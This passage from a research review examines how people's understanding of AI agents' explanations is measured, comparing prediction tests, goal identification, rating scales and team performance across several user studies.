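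Another way to avoid interrupting people is to explain after the work. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this, based on the debriefings that military teams hold after a mission. After building a house with an agent in Minecraft, a person can replay the game from both points of view and ask a language model why the agent did something. The paper describes an experiment with three rounds of building, with or without a review after each, but reports no results.

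### Has anyone replicated the expert penalty?

None of these later studies properly tested the finding that explanations slow down experts, so it has been neither replicated nor refuted. The cooking experiment comes closest, and its result is in the same direction: experienced players scored lower with messages. The difference was not significant, but the experiment was too small for that to count against the original finding.

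Even a significant result in the kitchen experiment would not have replicated the Minecraft claim that explanations affect experts and novices differently, because nearly all the kitchen players were experienced. They rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 92% gave themselves at least a 6. If messages had slowed these players down, the same messages might have slowed beginners down too.

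"Expert" also meant something different in each study. In Minecraft, it meant building quickly alone, and some of the "novices" might have counted as experienced gamers in the kitchen study. The expert penalty may not depend much on general familiarity with games if it arises because fast players have less time to save. The explanations also differed, since the Minecraft experts saw decision trees as well as short phrases.

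The other experiments provide even less evidence. In the study with editable trees, Paleja and colleagues found that gaming experience did not explain differences in final scores. This comparison tests only whether experienced players scored higher overall, not whether a visible tree helped them less than it helped others. Schadd and colleagues recruited people who were new to both kinds of mission, and Pandya and colleagues did not divide their participants by skill.

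The original Minecraft evidence is also weak, so answering the question would take a new experiment. Researchers would have to recruit both fast and slow players, sort them using a solo game before anyone sees an explanation, and test whether explanations affect the two groups differently.

Such a test needs many more people than any of these experiments had. Suppose status phrases help slow players by half a standard deviation and hold back fast players by the same amount. If each person saw only one version, an experiment would need about 125 people for an 80% chance of detecting that the phrases affect the two groups differently. If the phrases help slow players by that amount but don't affect fast ones, it would need about 500. Both estimates are this report's calculations and do not come from the studies. Having each person play with and without explanations, as in the Minecraft experiment,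 would reduce these numbers if the researchers also balanced the order of the rounds within each group.

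## Do prediction tests and ratings measure understanding?

An operator who supervises a team of agents has to anticipate what it will do, so a prediction test measures a skill the job requires. Researchers can also check predictions against what the agents did, but they have no similar way to check a participant's rating of how clear an explanation is.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described forward simulation and a second version of the test, counterfactual simulation, in which people also see the system's output and say what would have to change to get a different output. Both are simplified tasks that ordinary people can do. They consider a test in the real application, such as doctors making diagnoses, to be better evidence, but it costs much more.

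### Passing the test without understanding the agents

In some prediction tests, like the ones Boggess and colleagues used for the rescue robots, participants can look at the explanation while they answer. They can find the answers by comparing the explanation with the map, and would do just as well if the explanation described a fictional robot. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call this kind of test trivial for many explanations, because the explanation reveals the output.

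Open-book questions test whether people can find and use what an explanation contains. This can be a reasonable test, since an operator may have the explanation on screen while working. But if researchers say that people understand the agents better, readers will expect some of that understanding to remain when the explanation is gone.

A person can also do well on familiar situations by memorising them. Someone who has watched the StarCraft tanks attack enemy 1 first in several games will predict the next game correctly if it starts the same way. Operators need predictions most when a mission goes differently from usual, and success on routine cases is weak evidence that they can predict what the agents will do then.

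Predicting an action also differs from noticing that it is a mistake. A viewer of the tank game could learn that the agent ignores enemy tanks and predict this every time without asking whether the agent should ignore them, while another viewer might recognise the mistake immediately but not have predicted it.

*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes defining understanding as a set of abilities, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* treats prediction as only one of them. Older psychology experiments support the idea that people can have some of these abilities without others. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) cites one experiment in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict it better, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process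 well but understood it poorly.

A participant may also predict correctly without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises this problem for language models used in place of human participants, because these models can bypass the explanations they are supposed to test.

### A stricter test

Hase and Bansal designed an experiment to close most of these gaps. They tested 32 students on two AI models, one that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward simulation test had four steps:

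1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The explanations never covered the test inputs, so participants couldn't read the answers from them. Step 2 provided a baseline without explanations. Hase and Bansal chose inputs on which the model was right half the time, so someone who worked out the true answer and assumed that the model would agree would score only 50%. Participants had to answer every question, so they couldn't make an explanation that covers few cases look good by skipping the rest.

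In a second test, participants saw an input, the model's output and, in the second round, an explanation. They then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. These predictions are easier to score than answers about what would have to change, but they still test whether people know what the output depends on.

Under these conditions, explanations did little to improve people's predictions. Before seeing any explanations, people correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. Of the five kinds of explanation, the one that lists the most influential features with their weights raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points (p = 0.014). The other nine combinations of explanation and data changed accuracy by −2 to 5 points, and none of these changes was significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same 2,166 answers by type of test instead, the only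 significant gain was 9.5 points on edited inputs (p = 0.032), for explanations that compared the input with a similar known case.

Chance alone would produce one significant result in 20 comparisons on average, so the two found here are only slightly more than expected. But most of the 95% intervals extend 8 to 13 points either side of the estimate, so the experiment could have missed useful gains. No group studied the examples twice without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from seeing them a second time.

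In one failure, a model had labelled a review positive, and the explanation gave a single word, "bittersweet", as the condition for that output. The edited review had "teary" instead, and the model labelled it negative. The explanation no longer applied, and it didn't indicate what the model would do without the word. Explanations of agents can have the same limitation. For example, "The drone rescues the victim when it and vehicle 1 both detect it" doesn't cover what the drone does when vehicle 1 is elsewhere.

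### Asking what would change an agent's action

This kind of question needs some care with agents, because not every imaginable situation can occur. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) explains a single agent by finding a situation in which it would act differently. The situation must be a few steps away, follow from actions the agent is likely to take, and reliably produce the other action. Suppose an agent can fetch a red or a blue key and then open a door. It may be true that the agent would have gone to the door if it had already had the red key, but this is misleading if it always prefers the blue one.

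Test questions should meet similar requirements, because an operator gains little from knowing what the drone would do in a position it never reaches. Gyevnar and Towers add that an explanation of this type often contains the answer to the test question, so researchers would have to explain one situation and ask about another.

### Which safeguards the agent studies used

The table sorts the main prediction tests with agents by four safeguards.

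| Experiment | Explanation hidden during the test | New situations | Asked what would change the action | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue robots (three studies) | No | In some questions | No | No |
| Tank game | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| StarCraft with causal answers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minecraft viewers | Yes | In one of six questions | In one of six questions | Yes |
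| Agents that refuse requests | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Engineer and medic, with a language model's explanations | No | Only the next move in the same clip | No | Yes |

The studies of StarCraft squads and path-finding robots are missing because their participants only gave ratings or preferences.

The largest gains are in the two rows where people could read the explanation while they answered. This access may be part of the reason, but so may the poor baselines in the rescue-robot studies. An experiment could separate these causes by giving all participants the same explanation and taking it away from half of them before the questions.

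Only the Minecraft quiz asked what would change the partner's action, and its published results don't separate that question from the others.

### Asking for the goal instead of the next move

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can work out an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 online participants answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. Each question showed a moment in the game and an explanation of one agent's decision, and the participant picked that agent's goal from the four.

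| Explanation | Goals identified | How well people felt it helped them understand (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar past situation | 53% | 3.6 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 35% | 3.0 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 29% | 3.5 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 23% | 3.2 |

The study had no group without explanations, but this matters less than usual because each moment in the game appeared equally often with each of the four agents. Someone who saw only the game could therefore do no better than guessing, which would score 25%. A study of rescue robots could use the same design by training several teams with different priorities and showing them on the same map.

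One easy goal raised the score for expected rewards. Only the agent that tried to lose a life expected negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, the average was about 30% (calculated from the published figures). People who watched the video scored highest, but they still got almost half of the answers wrong, even though seeing the agent pursue its goal came close to showing them the answer.

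Other recent work measures explainability without people. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) learns logical rules that describe a policy, then computes measures from them, such as the distance between two sets of rules, to detect when agents in a team have come to agree. It covers both single agents and a cooperative warehouse. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such measures mainly for types of explanation that experiments with people have already validated.

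### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether results from a prediction test carry over to real decisions. Participants looked at 24 photos of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained half of its judgments by showing four photos of meals it classed as similar, and the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

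In one online experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations.

| Experiment | Measure | Similar photos | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
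| | Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| | Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding with its help | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| | Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| | Preferred by | 37% | 63% |

Photos helped people reject wrong advice more than the ingredient list did (p = 0.01), but the prediction test did not show this difference, since people predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation. The ratings favored different explanations in the two tasks. People who made the decisions preferred the ingredient list and trusted it more, even though they caught fewer errors with it.

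Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. Predicting the AI forces people to study its explanations, while people making a decision can just accept its recommendation. The Minecraft viewers and builders differed in the same way. In a third study, 11 people made the food decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photos, as people in the prediction experiment had. The researchers suspect that having to talk about the explanations made participants pay more attention to them, though the group was small.

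The reversal in preferences is the most solid finding, and the researchers got the same main results when they repeated both online experiments. The evidence that prediction scores mislead is weaker. Neither experiment found an overall difference in accuracy between the two kinds of explanation, so the prediction test was right in that respect. Accuracy differed only when the AI was wrong. That happened about three times per person with each kind of explanation, so the 15-point gap amounts to less than half a question per person. Still, an operator's main job is often to catch the AI's errors.

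Explanations also raised overall accuracy from 68% to 74% (p = 0.02), but the significance test treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent, which overstates the evidence. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 75%.

Shymanski and colleagues cite an earlier argument that researchers should judge explanations for human-AI teams by team performance, because neither ratings nor tests of mental models predict it well. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) similarly test shared understanding by having a person and a language model solve a puzzle together, because a model can appear to share an understanding just by repeating its partner's words. Team performance is the right measure of whether an explanation is useful, but researchers still need a prediction test to find out why it is or isn't.

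### Where the rating scales come from

Boggess and colleagues adapted their seven ratings from the 2018 report by Hoffman and colleagues, which contains two similar instruments. Researchers who did not build the system use the Explanation Goodness Checklist to judge the explanation itself. Users who have worked with the system complete the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which measures how well they *feel* they understand the system.

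Hoffman and colleagues took the qualities on the satisfaction scale, such as sufficient detail and completeness, from psychological research on explanation. At a meeting of explainable-AI researchers, 35 people then judged whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary. Answers were consistent across the items (a reliability of 0.86). Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30 (p just under 0.08).

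That last test shows only that the scale can probably separate good explanations from very bad ones, since the bad ones were sparse and partly false. It did not measure whether people who give high ratings understand more. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that satisfying explanations should lead to good mental models, which should lead to better performance. They also recommend measuring mental models in more than one way, and asking people who make predictions how confident they are and why.

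In the search-and-rescue studies, participants rated the explanations, as with the satisfaction scale, but Boggess and colleagues call the ratings "explanation goodness metrics" and test each quality separately. The reliability of 0.86 applies to the whole satisfaction scale, not to single items. Some items may also not suit a given task. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* dropped two of seven items because they assume that people know how to use the AI or how accurate it is, which participants in a prediction test don't. People who have never seen a robot team fail face a similar problem when they rate its reliability.

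### What ratings are good for

The best argument for ratings is that people can ignore an explanation they dislike. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people choose to pay attention to an explanation, and they warn that people may skip explanations that take too much effort. A prediction test can't detect this because participants have to read the explanations.

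Ratings are also useful alongside accuracy scores, because neither alone shows who is confident but wrong. Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should want users' beliefs to match an explanation's performance, since people with strong false beliefs may be worse off than those who received no explanation. Towers and colleagues found that, among people shown the sentence naming the next action, those who felt "very confident" identified 21% of the goals, compared with 29% for those who felt unconfident. With the video, confident people were right more often.

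Ratings are a poor substitute for a prediction test, however. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people rated the sentence almost as highly as the video but identified far fewer goals with it. Hase and Bansal had participants rate from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", then checked whether higher ratings went with correct predictions. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That interval includes zero, but it also includes an effect that would add up over several steps of the scale, so ratings could still be informative. An explanation that combined four methods was among the best rated in both tasks but did not clearly improve predictions in either.

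The results of the agent studies are similarly mixed. In the 2022 search-and-rescue study, ratings showed that the unfiltered answers were useless but barely differed between charts and animations. Ratings seem to reflect how an explanation reads, which matches how much people learn from it only when one of the texts is plainly bad.

Collecting ratings also becomes impractical as the number of explanations grows, and a program that answers questions about a robot team can write thousands. *Position* (2020), a paper on measuring explanations, concludes that satisfaction ratings work for one or a few explanations, but that larger numbers require better versions of the expert checklist.

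### Understanding has a price

A test score also leaves out how much effort it took to reach it. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, describe this trade-off mathematically. The information bottleneck is a general method for compressing a description while keeping what matters for some purpose. It looks for the summary Z that minimises

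I(X; Z) − β · I(Z; Y)

Here X is the full description, such as everything about the agents' situation, and Y is what the person needs to know, such as the agents' next action. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The first term is the summary's complexity and the second is how informative it is. The number β sets how much complexity to accept for more information. Sanneman and colleagues use experiments with people to connect complexity to workload and informativeness to understanding.

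In these terms, the warehouse answer with 153 things that may need to happen is complex and barely informative, so no value of β would make it better than a short list of the most likely ones. The Minecraft phrase suits a low β, when the person is busy building, and the decision tree suits a higher one, when the person has time to watch. The formula measures the information in the explanation, not what the person absorbs, so the tree would score the same even if the builder never looked at it.

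Researchers also have to choose what a summary should help people judge. If it is the agents' next action, the best summary tells an operator what the agents will do. If it is whether that action is a mistake, the summary also has to say what the agents should do, and a prediction test would not measure the value of that information.
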